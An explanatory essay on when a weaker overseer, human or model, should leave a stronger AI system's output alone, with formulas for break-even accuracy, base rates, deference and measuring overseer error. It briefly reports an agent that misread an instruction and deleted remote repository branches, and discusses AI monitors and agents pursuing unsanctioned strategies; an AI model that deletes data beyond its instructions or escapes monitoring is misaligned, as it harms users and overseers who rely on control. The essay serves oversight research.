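# When a weaker overseer should leave a stronger system's output alone

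## What an overseer decides and how intervening can do harm

In oversight, one party (the overseer) checks the work of another (the system) and has the power to change the result. The overseer may be a person or an AI model, and the system may be a person, a model or a simpler algorithm. In familiar cases the overseer is the more able of the two, as when a senior doctor reviews a junior doctor's diagnosis. With AI, the overseer is often the less able one, and a person or a small model checks work it could not have produced.

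In each case, the overseer can defer, which means leaving the output as it stands, or intervene, which covers anything that can change the outcome, including a question, an edit, a replacement, a rejection or a halt. Intervening does harm whenever the overseer's corrections spoil more than they repair, even though it feels like the careful option. A weaker overseer can do this harm without noticing.

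### Editor, judge and monitor

An editor changes the output and passes on a new version, so an editor's mistake goes straight into the finished work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models this role in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. The reviewing model read a programming problem and a draft solution, could not run the code, and returned either the unchanged draft or a rewritten version as the final program.

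A judge gives a verdict and writes nothing new. It marks an answer right or wrong, accepts or rejects a paper, or picks one of two candidates. The harm from a bad verdict depends on what follows it. After a rejection, the system may produce a worse answer, or the rejection may just lower a score that somebody later relies on.

A monitor watches an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running commands or editing files, and can stop an action before it takes effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls this a core approach to overseeing agents and notes that the monitor is now commonly a language model. In the coding agent Claude Code, for example, auto mode sends each action through a classifier instead of asking the user to approve it (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic's engineers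 keep a log of what such a check should catch, including a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. When a monitor stops a harmless action, the work the agent would have done is lost.

Real overseers mix the roles. A journal editor rejects some papers and rewrites sentences in others.

### The four outcomes of a check

Whatever the role, the overseer either flags an output as wrong or lets it stand. The output itself is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

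| | Overseer flags it | Overseer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Error caught | Error missed |
| Output is right | False alarm | Right output left alone |

Two rates describe how well an overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. If an overseer flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 right ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

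An overseer can flag an output without changing it. A change is a fix if it turns a wrong output right, and a break if it turns a right output wrong. Some changes are neither, as when an overseer catches a wrong sum but replaces it with another wrong sum, or wastes effort rewriting a sound program into a different sound program. The measure that matters is the net effect, which is fixes minus breaks as a share of all outputs checked.

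The capability gap is the system's accuracy minus the overseer's when each works alone on the same tasks. It is positive when the system is stronger.

In the code-review experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106 of 116 programming problems alone (91.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 83 (71.6%), so the capability gap was 19.8 points when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs. Xiang and colleagues counted 3 fixes and 13 breaks in that review, a net effect of −8.6 points. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it made 26 fixes and 5 breaks, a net effect of +18.1 points.

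When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 of the 10 wrong ones (30%) and spoiled 13 of the 106 right ones (12%). The review left 10 fewer correct programs, even though the repair rate was higher than the spoil rate, because Claude had written far more right programs than wrong ones. The better the system, the smaller the share of right answers an overseer can spoil before its review does more harm than good. A short formula makes this trade-off exact.

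This result comes from one pair of models on self-contained puzzles, and the set-up may have encouraged breaks. The reviewer always had to write out a final program, without first deciding whether to intervene, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 rewrote too often as a result. The pattern also appears in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), which tested 48 pairings in which a weaker model reviewed a stronger one. The review significantly lowered accuracy in 22 of them and raised it in 8.

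### An edit that reads better and is wrong

An invented case shows how a competent person can break a correct sentence. A medical researcher gives a drug to 40 patients and a placebo to another 40. Twenty-four recover on the drug (60%) and eighteen on the placebo (45%). She writes, "Recovery rates in the two groups were not significantly different." An editor who writes well but has never studied statistics changes this to, "Recovery rates in the two groups were the same."

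The new sentence is better prose because it is shorter and replaces a denial with a positive statement. In everyday English "significant" means large or important, so the original looks like a roundabout way of saying there was no difference worth mentioning.

To a statistician, though, the original sentence is about the strength of the evidence. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would still produce a gap of at least 15 points in either direction in roughly 18 trials out of 100. "Not significantly different" means only that this is too often for the researcher to rule out chance. She has not ruled out a real effect either. The usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 7 points in the placebo's favour to about 37 points in the drug's favour, so the drug may be useless or may help more than one patient in three.

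The trial left open whether there was a difference, so it doesn't support the words "the same." To justify them, the researcher would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. With recovery rates like these, that takes several hundred patients in each group, and she had 40.

So the editor raised a false alarm about a correct output and broke it. It is hard to see how she could have noticed, because her skill with prose gave her a good reason for the change and she lacked the statistical knowledge that would have stopped her. "Significantly" does not look like a technical term. If the researcher had written "p = 0.18", the editor would probably have left it alone. Because the paper carries the researcher's name, a doctor who reads it will take "the same" for the expert's finding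 and may stop using a drug that works.

Some of the breaks in the code-review experiment look similar. Reading individual cases by hand, Xiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had replaced one of Claude's working methods for computing a running median with a rewrite that failed the tests. Claude, a stronger reviewer, also broke a program of its own that already passed by changing how it handled a delicate boundary case. These are selected examples, and nobody counted how common such breaks are.

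### Why a weaker overseer does the checking

People use weak overseers, despite the damage they can do, partly because they cost less. A small classifier can check every action an agent takes for a few extra tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), whereas a person or a top model would be slow or expensive. But the saving is real only if the checking helps. Adding GPT-5.5's review to Claude's programs raised the price per problem from about 23 cents to 38 cents and lowered the pass rate.

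A better argument for a second reviewer is independence. Zhang and Shrestha point out that peer review, code review and second medical opinions all seek a second, independent perspective. The second party can be useful without being the better one. GPT-5.5 did make three fixes, and in one of them it found a structure in the problem that Claude had missed.

Somebody also has to be accountable for a decision, and the law often specifies who must be able to reverse it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act lists what a human overseer of a high-risk AI system must be able to do, including disregarding, overriding or reversing its output and interrupting its operation. The list also includes remaining aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Overseers hold these powers because of their role, even if they are not the better judge of the case at hand.

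For the most capable systems, there may be nobody stronger to ask. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe this as a dependency trap, in which people most want AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need expert judgement to know whether the AI is still reliable there.

Scalable oversight is the field that studies this problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe its aim as developing methods that let weaker but trustworthy overseers supervise and constrain stronger systems. The overseers may be people, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators. "Scalable" expresses the hope that a method will keep working as systems become more capable.

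An oversight method should do better than doing nothing and accepting the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested how hard that is. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person could question a chatbot whose own direct answers were right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot. This was still 4 points below the chatbot's 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The chatbot dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but every oversight method still needs to be compared with simply accepting the system's answer.

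### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In some fields, systems have overtaken the people and programs that mark their work. The clearest cases are in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished research-level problems contributed by specialists. The score looked lower at first because several more of Astra's answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every case.

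A month earlier, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had asked physicists to audit apparent failures on several standard tests. On four of the tests, the physicists looked only at the 250 questions where the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model. They traced 12 to a mistake by the model. In 95 cases the question and the reference answer were sound and the model was right, but the grader had marked it wrong. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same number. The remaining 143 questions were defective, with a wrong reference answer or a missing assumption, so they do not all count as right answers marked wrong.

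Checking is still useful. The specialists in the first study found their errors because they looked again after a disagreement. But when a system is this accurate, an overseer should treat a disagreement as evidence that either of them may be wrong.

Developers are handing more of the checking to machines. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents developers run internally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening.

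### Being right and being trustworthy

An overseer can have two different reasons to leave an output alone, and they are easy to confuse. The first is accuracy, meaning that the system is more likely than the overseer to be right. The second is trustworthiness, meaning that the system is aiming at what the overseer wants.

A client who asks a tax adviser whether an expense is deductible does well to defer, because the adviser knows the law far better. If the client then asks which investment fund to buy, and the adviser earns a commission on one of them, the adviser's knowledge is no longer a reason to defer. It may even make matters worse, because the client is in no position to spot a slanted argument. A loyal friend who knows nothing about tax would not mislead the client but would often be wrong. When researchers in scalable oversight call a judge "trusted" and a model "untrusted", they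 are referring to this kind of loyalty, which does not make the judge's answers any more accurate.

The same distinction applies to what monitors look for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and from the pursuit of a strategy that nobody sanctioned. A mistake is a failure of accuracy. An unauthorised action may be one too, if the agent misread its instructions. But an agent that knowingly pursues its own plan has a different aim, and a high test score does not protect against that. An overseer can infer a good deal about Astra's ability in physics from its score of 49 out of 50, but next to nothing about its aims.

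Whether a system shares the overseer's aims therefore needs a separate argument. Until we reach that question, we assume that the system tries to do what the overseer wants and makes only honest mistakes.

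## Calculating whether an intervention is worth making

The result of a check depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs, as GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs showed. Following 1,000 outputs through a check shows how much this mix matters for any overseer.

Call the system's accuracy s, so that 1,000 × (1 − s) of the outputs are wrong and 1,000 × s are right. Multiply the wrong ones by the detection rate and by the share of detected errors that end in a fix, and the result is the number of fixes. Multiply the right ones by the false-alarm rate and by the share of false alarms that end in a break, and the result is the number of breaks. Subtracting breaks from fixes and dividing by 1,000 gives the net effect of the whole policy:

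> net effect = (1 − s) × detection rate × share of detected errors fixed − s × false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that break the output

The two factors after (1 − s) multiply to the repair rate, the share of all wrong outputs that the review turns right. The two after s multiply to the spoil rate, the share of all right outputs that it turns wrong. Setting fixes equal to breaks gives the accuracy at which the review stops paying:

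> break-even accuracy = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + spoil rate)

If the system's accuracy is above the break-even point, the overseer does better by leaving everything alone than by correcting whatever it flags. GPT-5.5 had a repair rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 12%, so its break-even point was 71%, and Claude's accuracy was 91%. When Claude oversaw GPT-5.5, it had a repair rate of 79% and a spoil rate of 6%, so its break-even point was 93%, far above GPT-5.5's accuracy. Even a small spoil rate can outweigh the repairs. If a system is right 95% of the time, an overseer with a repair rate of 30% does net harm once it spoils more than 1.6% of the right outputs.

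The formula doesn't include the overseer's own accuracy. Capability affects the result only through the repair and spoil rates, which an overseer has to estimate from past cases. A weak overseer can have a high repair rate if the errors are easier to spot than to avoid. Rewriting too freely can give even a strong overseer a high spoil rate.

### Why most flags on a strong system are false

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and an overseer detects 80% of its errors with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the overseer flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 right ones. Only 40 of its 230 flags, about 17%, are correct. The same overseer looks very different when it checks systems of other strengths:

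| System's accuracy | Wrong outputs flagged, per 1,000 | Right outputs flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The overseer is the same in every row, but its flags become less reliable because there are fewer errors to find. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. It is hard for the overseer to notice, since a false alarm feels the same as a real one. An overseer who learned the job on a system that was right half the time will correctly remember that its objections to that system were usually sound.

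Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more errors. If the overseer caught every error made by the system that is right 95% of the time, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 17% to 21%. Halving its false-alarm rate instead would raise that share to 30%.

Flagging an error helps only if it leads to a fix. Even if this overseer fixed all 40 errors it caught, it would do net harm if it also broke more than 21% of the 190 correct outputs it flagged. A flagged output is still more than three times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so the flags are useful for choosing which outputs to check again. They are too weak to justify changing every flagged output.

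### Three reviewers of the same system

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) recorded the outcome of every flag, so the whole formula can be filled in. The system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems alone. A reviewing model read each problem and solution, without the reference answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written criticism. The system revised each rejected solution once.

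Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions: the system itself, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-tier model from OpenAI), and Llama-3.1-8B (a weak model from Meta that could solve almost none of the problems).

| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged (of 48) | Right answers flagged (of 52) | Fixes | Breaks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| Mid-tier model | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
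| Weakest model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The self-reviewer found the most errors, but its gain of 6 points is too small to distinguish from chance on 100 problems. The mid-tier reviewer found fewer errors but had a clear gain of 12 points. The weakest reviewer changed no answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

The self-reviewer fixed 9 of 48 wrong answers (a repair rate of 19%) and broke 3 of 52 right ones (a spoil rate of 6%). With these rates in the formula, self-review raises the accuracy of a system that is right 52% of the time, but would lower it for a system that is right more than about 76% of the time. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the fixes would add 0.9 percentage points and the breaks would take away 5.5, a net loss of about 4.5 points.

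That projection holds the self-reviewer's rates fixed, but in practice they would change. As a system improves, it tends to lose its obvious mistakes first, so the remaining errors are usually harder to spot. A lower detection rate would lower the break-even point below 76%, though a better system could also raise it by writing clearer solutions that draw fewer false alarms. The counts are so small that one fewer break would have put the break-even point at 83%, and one more would have put it at 71%.

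The mid-tier reviewer spoiled none of the 52 right answers it saw, so the formula gives no break-even point below 100%. But 52 answers are too few to show that it never spoils one. If its true spoil rate were 5.6%, it would still leave all 52 intact about one time in twenty, and its review would do more harm than good once more than about 82% of the original answers were right.

The two reviewers differ most in their false alarms, with 18 from the self-reviewer and 1 from the mid-tier model. Tanveer concludes that people choosing a reviewer should care more about how often its objections are right than about how many errors it finds. This matters more when the system is stronger. If both reviewers kept their rates of catching errors and raising false alarms on a system that was right 95% of the time, 11% of the self-reviewer's flags would be correct, compared with 61% of the mid-tier model's.

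The system fixed 9 of the 41 errors that the self-reviewer caught and 12 of the 27 that the mid-tier model caught. Usually, it replaced one wrong answer with another. In a 2026 study that Tanveer discusses, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade found that revisions after a flagged error were still wrong between 53% and 94% of the time, depending on the models and the test. An overseer that assumes every error it catches will be fixed will overestimate how much it helps.

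### How a stubborn system hides a bad overseer

The self-reviewer broke only three right answers because the system ignored most of its bad advice. After 15 of the 18 false alarms, the system returned the same correct answer, and after the other three it switched to a wrong one. In one of those three cases, the reviewer objected to the correct answer, 17, with an irrelevant argument about the nine-point circle of a triangle, and the system changed it to 7.

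If the system had given in to all 18 false alarms and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, its accuracy would have dropped to 43%, 9 points lower than with no review. A more obedient system might also have acted on good criticism that this one ignored. But even if it had fixed all nine wrong answers that this one left unchanged after the self-reviewer's objections, its accuracy would only have matched the accuracy with no review.

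The share of false alarms that break an output therefore depends on what can block the overseer's changes before they reach the final version. Here the overseer's objections went to a system that resisted changing its output, but an editor with the self-reviewer's judgement would change the output directly. An overseer that does little damage in one arrangement can do more than expected when moved to another.

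Resisting criticism can also make results worse, though. In another 2026 study that Tanveer describes, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of organising criticism among models solving mathematics problems. A dedicated reviewer was more precise than an open discussion among the models (86% against 64%), but it led to worse results because its useful criticisms were less likely to change the answer.

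Tanveer presents the experiment as a pilot, with one system, one set of problems and one prompt for the reviewers. All the answers were plain numbers, and each reviewer saw only the last 2,000 characters of a solution. A provider's usage limit cut off 16% of the mid-tier model's reviews, and these were counted as acceptances, so the model's real detection rate may be higher than 56%. Tanveer gives no figure for how many problems the mid-tier model could solve alone, so the capability gap is unknown. The experiment shows how to do the calculation, but its rates should not be applied to other overseers.

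### Deciding a single case when the stakes are unequal

The policy formula counts every fix and every break as one. Real cases differ in what is at stake, and an overseer looking at one output may know something about that output in particular. For a single case, it needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that this output is wrong, given everything the overseer knows, including the fact that it flagged it.
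- G is the gain to expect if the output is wrong, which is the value of a fix times the chance that the intervention achieves one.
- L is the loss to expect if the output is right, which is the harm of a break times the chance that the intervention causes one.
- c is the cost of acting at all, in time, money or delay.

The overseer should intervene when

> p × G > (1 − p) × L + c

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than (L + c) ÷ (G + L). When the gain and the loss are equal and acting is free, this threshold is 50%. A flag that is correct 17% of the time falls far short of it.

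Unequal stakes can move the threshold almost anywhere. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. If the deletion is a mistake, stopping it saves 40 hours of work. If the deletion is right, stopping it wastes one hour. Each stop also takes six minutes to handle. The threshold is then 1.1 ÷ 41, a little under 3%, so the overseer should act on a flag that has a 17% chance of being right. Across 1,000 such deletions, stopping every flagged one saves 1,600 hours through 40 correct stops and loses 213 hours to 190 false alarms and the handling of all 230 stops.

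The editor who wanted to change "not significantly different" to "the same" faced the opposite stakes. Her edit would make the sentence slightly smoother if she was right, but doctors would read a false finding if she was wrong. If we count the gain as 1 and the loss as 20, she should have left the sentence alone unless she was more than 95% sure she was right.

The rule is easy to abuse, because an overseer can justify nearly any intervention by imagining a large enough disaster. It is safer to set the stakes for a type of case before there is a particular output to judge. The choice of intervention also matters, since each one has its own G, L and c. Asking the system a question usually has a small L, because the system can keep a right answer after being questioned about it.

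### Knowing something the system does not

Odds help show how strong the evidence against an output must be. Before anyone checks it, an output from a system that is right 95% of the time has odds of 1 to 19 of being wrong. If an overseer detects 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 20% of right outputs, it is four times as likely to flag a wrong output as a right one. Its flag therefore raises the odds to 4 to 19, or a 17% chance that the output is wrong. Bringing the original odds to even would take evidence nineteen times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. A single fact can provide evidence that strong, though a general sense that something is off seldom does.

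The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book comparing clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. A formula that predicts well whether a certain professor will go to the cinema gives a high probability for tonight. Someone who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule the formula, however good its record. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data contained none, so it has no way to take one into account. The person overruling it needs no special skill at prediction, only knowledge of the injury and the common sense to see that it will probably keep the professor at home.

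Private information of this kind is the main reason for a weaker overseer to override a stronger system. To depart from the usual rate, the overseer needs to know of a difference that bears on the outcome, and a feeling that this case is special is not enough. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. But the cases the system got right were also unique, so uniqueness alone does not justify an override.

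*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database expert" deserves deference because she has more information, and an "analyst expert" because she is better at working out what the information implies. A strong AI system is often both. But it can be the better analyst and still lack a fact about the case that the overseer has, such as what the client said on the phone this morning.

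Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes a similar distinction using a weather forecaster whose judgement you trust. She thinks there is a 5% chance of rain, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe roughly what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her and guess. In symbols, if her probabilities are P′ and your extra information is X, your probability for a claim H should be P′(H given X), whereas complete deference would make it P′(H).

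This suggests that an overseer who knows something the system doesn't should tell the system before overruling its answer. A person who seeds clouds may have little idea how much difference seeding makes, but a forecaster who is told about it can work that out. If the person can't ask her again, they have to estimate how much knowing about the seeding would have changed her forecast, and should leave the rest of it unchanged.

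Some private information concerns the state of the adviser. Elga imagines that the forecaster has all the data but is visibly drunk. Similarly, an overseer might know that an AI system had read a damaged file. Elga also allows that an opinion can itself be a reason to distrust the adviser. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain aubergines tomorrow, it would be sensible to conclude that she had gone mad. A weaker overseer should rarely dismiss an answer on these grounds, because a correct answer from a much stronger system can look absurd too. The specialists who first marked GPT-6 Astra's physics answers wrong had good credentials and a worked solution.

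To tell a real broken leg from an imagined one, it helps to check whether the system already had the fact and whether a competent person who learned it would change the answer. The editor fails the first check, because she knew nothing about the sentence that the researcher didn't also know.

People may often think they have spotted a broken leg, a decisive fact the formula lacks, when they haven't. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl looked back on 136 studies that had compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The clinicians predicted better in no more than 5% of them. If such facts came up often and clinicians recognised them reliably, the clinicians should have done better in more of the studies. This evidence is indirect, because predicting unaided is a different task from amending a formula's prediction. Studies of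 people adjusting expert forecasts are a closer test.

A claim to private information is also a kind of flag, so an overseer can record how often its claims turn out to be right. If it has overridden the system 30 times because of something it knew that the system didn't, and was right 10 times, then most of the exceptions it saw were not real exceptions.

### What an overseer accepts when it defers

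Systems are fallible, and many express doubt about their own answers, so an overseer needs a standard for deference that allows for uncertainty. The simplest standard is to copy the expert's probability. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that reports a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. Someone who defers to the app also assigns a 30% probability to a hurricane there.

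Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that always copying an expert's opinions fails when the expert is "modest", meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones to trust. If you learn exactly what a modest expert's opinions are, you become certain that it holds them, which the expert itself doubts, so you can't match it on every point. Dorst and colleagues propose a different condition, which they call Value: you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They compare this to granting a power of attorney.

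More formally, take any set of options, and let S be the strategy of choosing whichever option the expert's probabilities favour. Value requires that your own expectation of the result of S is at least as high as your expectation of any single option O you could have picked yourself:

> E(S) ≥ E(O), for every option O in every decision

where E is the expected result by your own lights. An example with two possibilities, a and b, shows how it works. You think them equally likely, and you must bet on one, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you choose for yourself, you expect to come out at 0. One expert gives a 90% probability when a is true and gives b an 80% probability when b is true. This expert is never certain, but following it wins the bet either way, so you should defer. Another expert always gives an 80% probability to whichever possibility is false. Following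 that one loses the bet every time. An earlier principle meant to allow for modest experts does not rule out deferring to the second expert, and Value does.

Value is hard to check directly because it covers every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. Total Trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold, if all you learn is that the expert's estimate is at least as high as the threshold, your own estimate should be too. They also prove that Value holds exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

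This is a stricter test than the policy formula, which only covers whether to keep an output or change it. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence in each answer but is right 95% of the time. An overseer who could not beat 95% should keep the system's answers. Now suppose that acting on an answer gains 1 if the answer is right and loses 50 if it is wrong. The expected result is a gain of about 0.5 at 99% accuracy and a loss of about 1.5 at 95%. An overseer who also adopted the system's confidence would therefore act when it should not. Total Trust also fails here, because the overseer should be 95% confident when the system reports 99%, though it can still reasonably defer to the system's answers.

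Roussos defends copying an expert's probabilities even when they are not calibrated. A layperson usually knows that the expert's probabilities are somewhat off, but not in which direction, and can still expect to do better with them than with a guess. That is reasonable when there is no record of the expert's accuracy. But an overseer who knows that answers the system gave with 99% confidence were right 95% of the time should correct for the overconfidence.

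Deference can also be limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* reaches a matching result for single questions: you trust someone on a question exactly when you expect them to be more accurate than you about it. So an overseer can leave a system's mathematics alone and still correct what it says about the customer. The overseer also defers only about probabilities and still uses its own values to judge which outcomes are good, so none of these conditions gives it a reason to adopt the system's aims.

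All of them rest on the overseer's own expectations, which it can form badly. Elga describes a tempting mistake in which you regard a friend as your equal, disagree with her on a series of questions, and assume each time that she was the one who erred. After enough disagreements you conclude that you are the better judge, though you have learned only that you disagree. An overseer makes the same mistake if it scores its flags by its own verdicts. Every flag then counts as an error caught, so the false-alarm rate is zero and, by the formula, every intervention is worth making.

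## Finding out who is right when overseer and system disagree

An overseer's own verdicts can't show how often it is wrong, so somebody else has to settle its disagreements with the system. The best time to do this is during a trial period, before the overseer has any power to change outputs. During the trial, the overseer records what it would have flagged, and nobody acts on those flags.

1. Collect the cases in which the overseer and the system disagree. If there are too many to settle, draw a random sample, because the memorable cases are rarely typical.
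2. Give each case to a referee who is better informed than the overseer. The referee doesn't have to be more capable than the system. More time, a reference work or knowledge of how the case turned out may be enough.
3. Hide who said what. Put both answers into the same format and shuffle their order, so that the referee can't side with a colleague or with the machine.
4. Slip in some outputs containing errors you planted yourself, and count how many of them the overseer flags.
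5. Log every verdict, with the reason, when the overseer gives it. Repeat the trial whenever the system, the overseer or the kind of work changes.

### How much fifty disagreements can show

Suppose the overseer flagged 50 outputs and the referee finds that 8 of them really were wrong. The overseer was right 16% of the time, but another 50 flags would have given a somewhat different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well:

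> [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.16), n is the number of cases (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 8% to 29%.

Whether that interval is narrow enough depends on the threshold for intervening. If the stakes are equal and intervening itself has no downside, the threshold is 50%. The whole interval lies below that, so 50 cases are enough to conclude that this overseer should leave the outputs alone. For the agent about to delete a folder, the threshold was just under 3%, so the same 50 cases would justify stopping every flagged deletion. If the threshold were 25%, it would fall inside the interval, and the trial would not show whether to intervene. Two hundred cases with the same share of correct flags would narrow the interval to between 12% and 22%, low enough to conclude that the overseer should not intervene.

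When the overseer proposes its own answer, both sides may be wrong. Suppose the overseer was right in 8 of 50 disagreements, the system in 30, and neither in 12. Replacing the system's answer every time would fix 8 answers and break 30. If the system had instead been right in only 5 and neither in 37, the overseer would still be right 16% of the time, but replacing every answer would fix 8 and break 5. The referee should therefore record "both wrong" as a separate result.

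### Planting errors to find the misses

Reviewing disagreements can reveal the overseer's false alarms but not its misses, because the two sides agree when the overseer accepts an error. A referee could look for misses by rechecking some of the accepted outputs, but this is slow when the system is strong. In the earlier example, the overseer flagged 230 of 1,000 outputs from a system that was right 95% of the time. It accepted the other 770, of which 10 were wrong, so the referee would have to check 77 accepted outputs, on average, to find one miss.

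Planting errors is quicker. You take an output you know to be right, change one thing to make it wrong, and put it among the ordinary ones. Because you made the error, you know what the overseer's verdict should be, even if the system is much stronger than you. If the overseer flags 16 of 20 such outputs, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of the mistakes that AI research tools make, such as invented references, reversed cause and effect, and dropped qualifications. They then wrote the same kinds of mistake into sentences from AI-written reports. They only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which takes far less expertise than checking a claim from scratch.

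The method also works on images. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI judge that rates how well a drone's software has traced power lines in a photograph. The researchers added artificial fog, rain, snow, shadow and glare in steps of known severity, and the judge's confidence fell as the pictures got worse.

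A detection rate measured with planted errors probably overstates how well an overseer catches a very strong system's own errors, which may be subtler than anything a weaker party would think to plant. It is still much better than no estimate.

With both rates in hand, you can also estimate how often the system is wrong from the flags alone:

> share of outputs wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

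That overseer, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, flags 23% of the outputs. The formula correctly gives the share of all outputs that are wrong as 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate, and would have been 8% if you had assumed 18%, or less than 2% if you had assumed 22%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this fragility by estimating all three quantities together. They combine a few human-labelled outputs with many that only the judge has evaluated, and keep the judge's two rates within the range that the human labels support, which is wide when there are few labels. Their method lowered the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%, and a version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30%.

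### Judges that mark by their own answers

A judge without an answer key may mark an answer by comparing it with the one it would have given. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the marks. They took 71 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and used one model's answers as the key for marking the others.

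The outcome depends on how often two models make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

The table below uses the 60% figure, and the other numbers are invented. The judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and marks two systems, one better than itself and one worse.

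| Out of 1,000 questions | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | 560 |
| Only the system right | 160 | 40 |
| Only the judge right | 10 | 240 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 24 | 96 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 16 | 64 |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 81.4% | 65.6% |

The judge counts an answer as right whenever it matches its own, so its verdict is off by a simple difference:

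> judged accuracy − true accuracy = share where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the system is right

The judge scores the stronger system, which often gives right answers that the judge doesn't have, almost 14 points too low. It scores the weaker system, which repeats many of the judge's mistakes, almost 6 points too high. The judge's scores therefore show a gap of 16 points between the systems, when the true gap is 35.

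If this judge oversaw the stronger system, it would flag 186 answers, and only 26 of those (14%) would be wrong. It would miss the other 24 of the system's 50 errors because it makes the same errors.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An overseer from another supplier is therefore less independent than one might hope. Kim and colleagues advise measuring each judge's error on each model against known answers.

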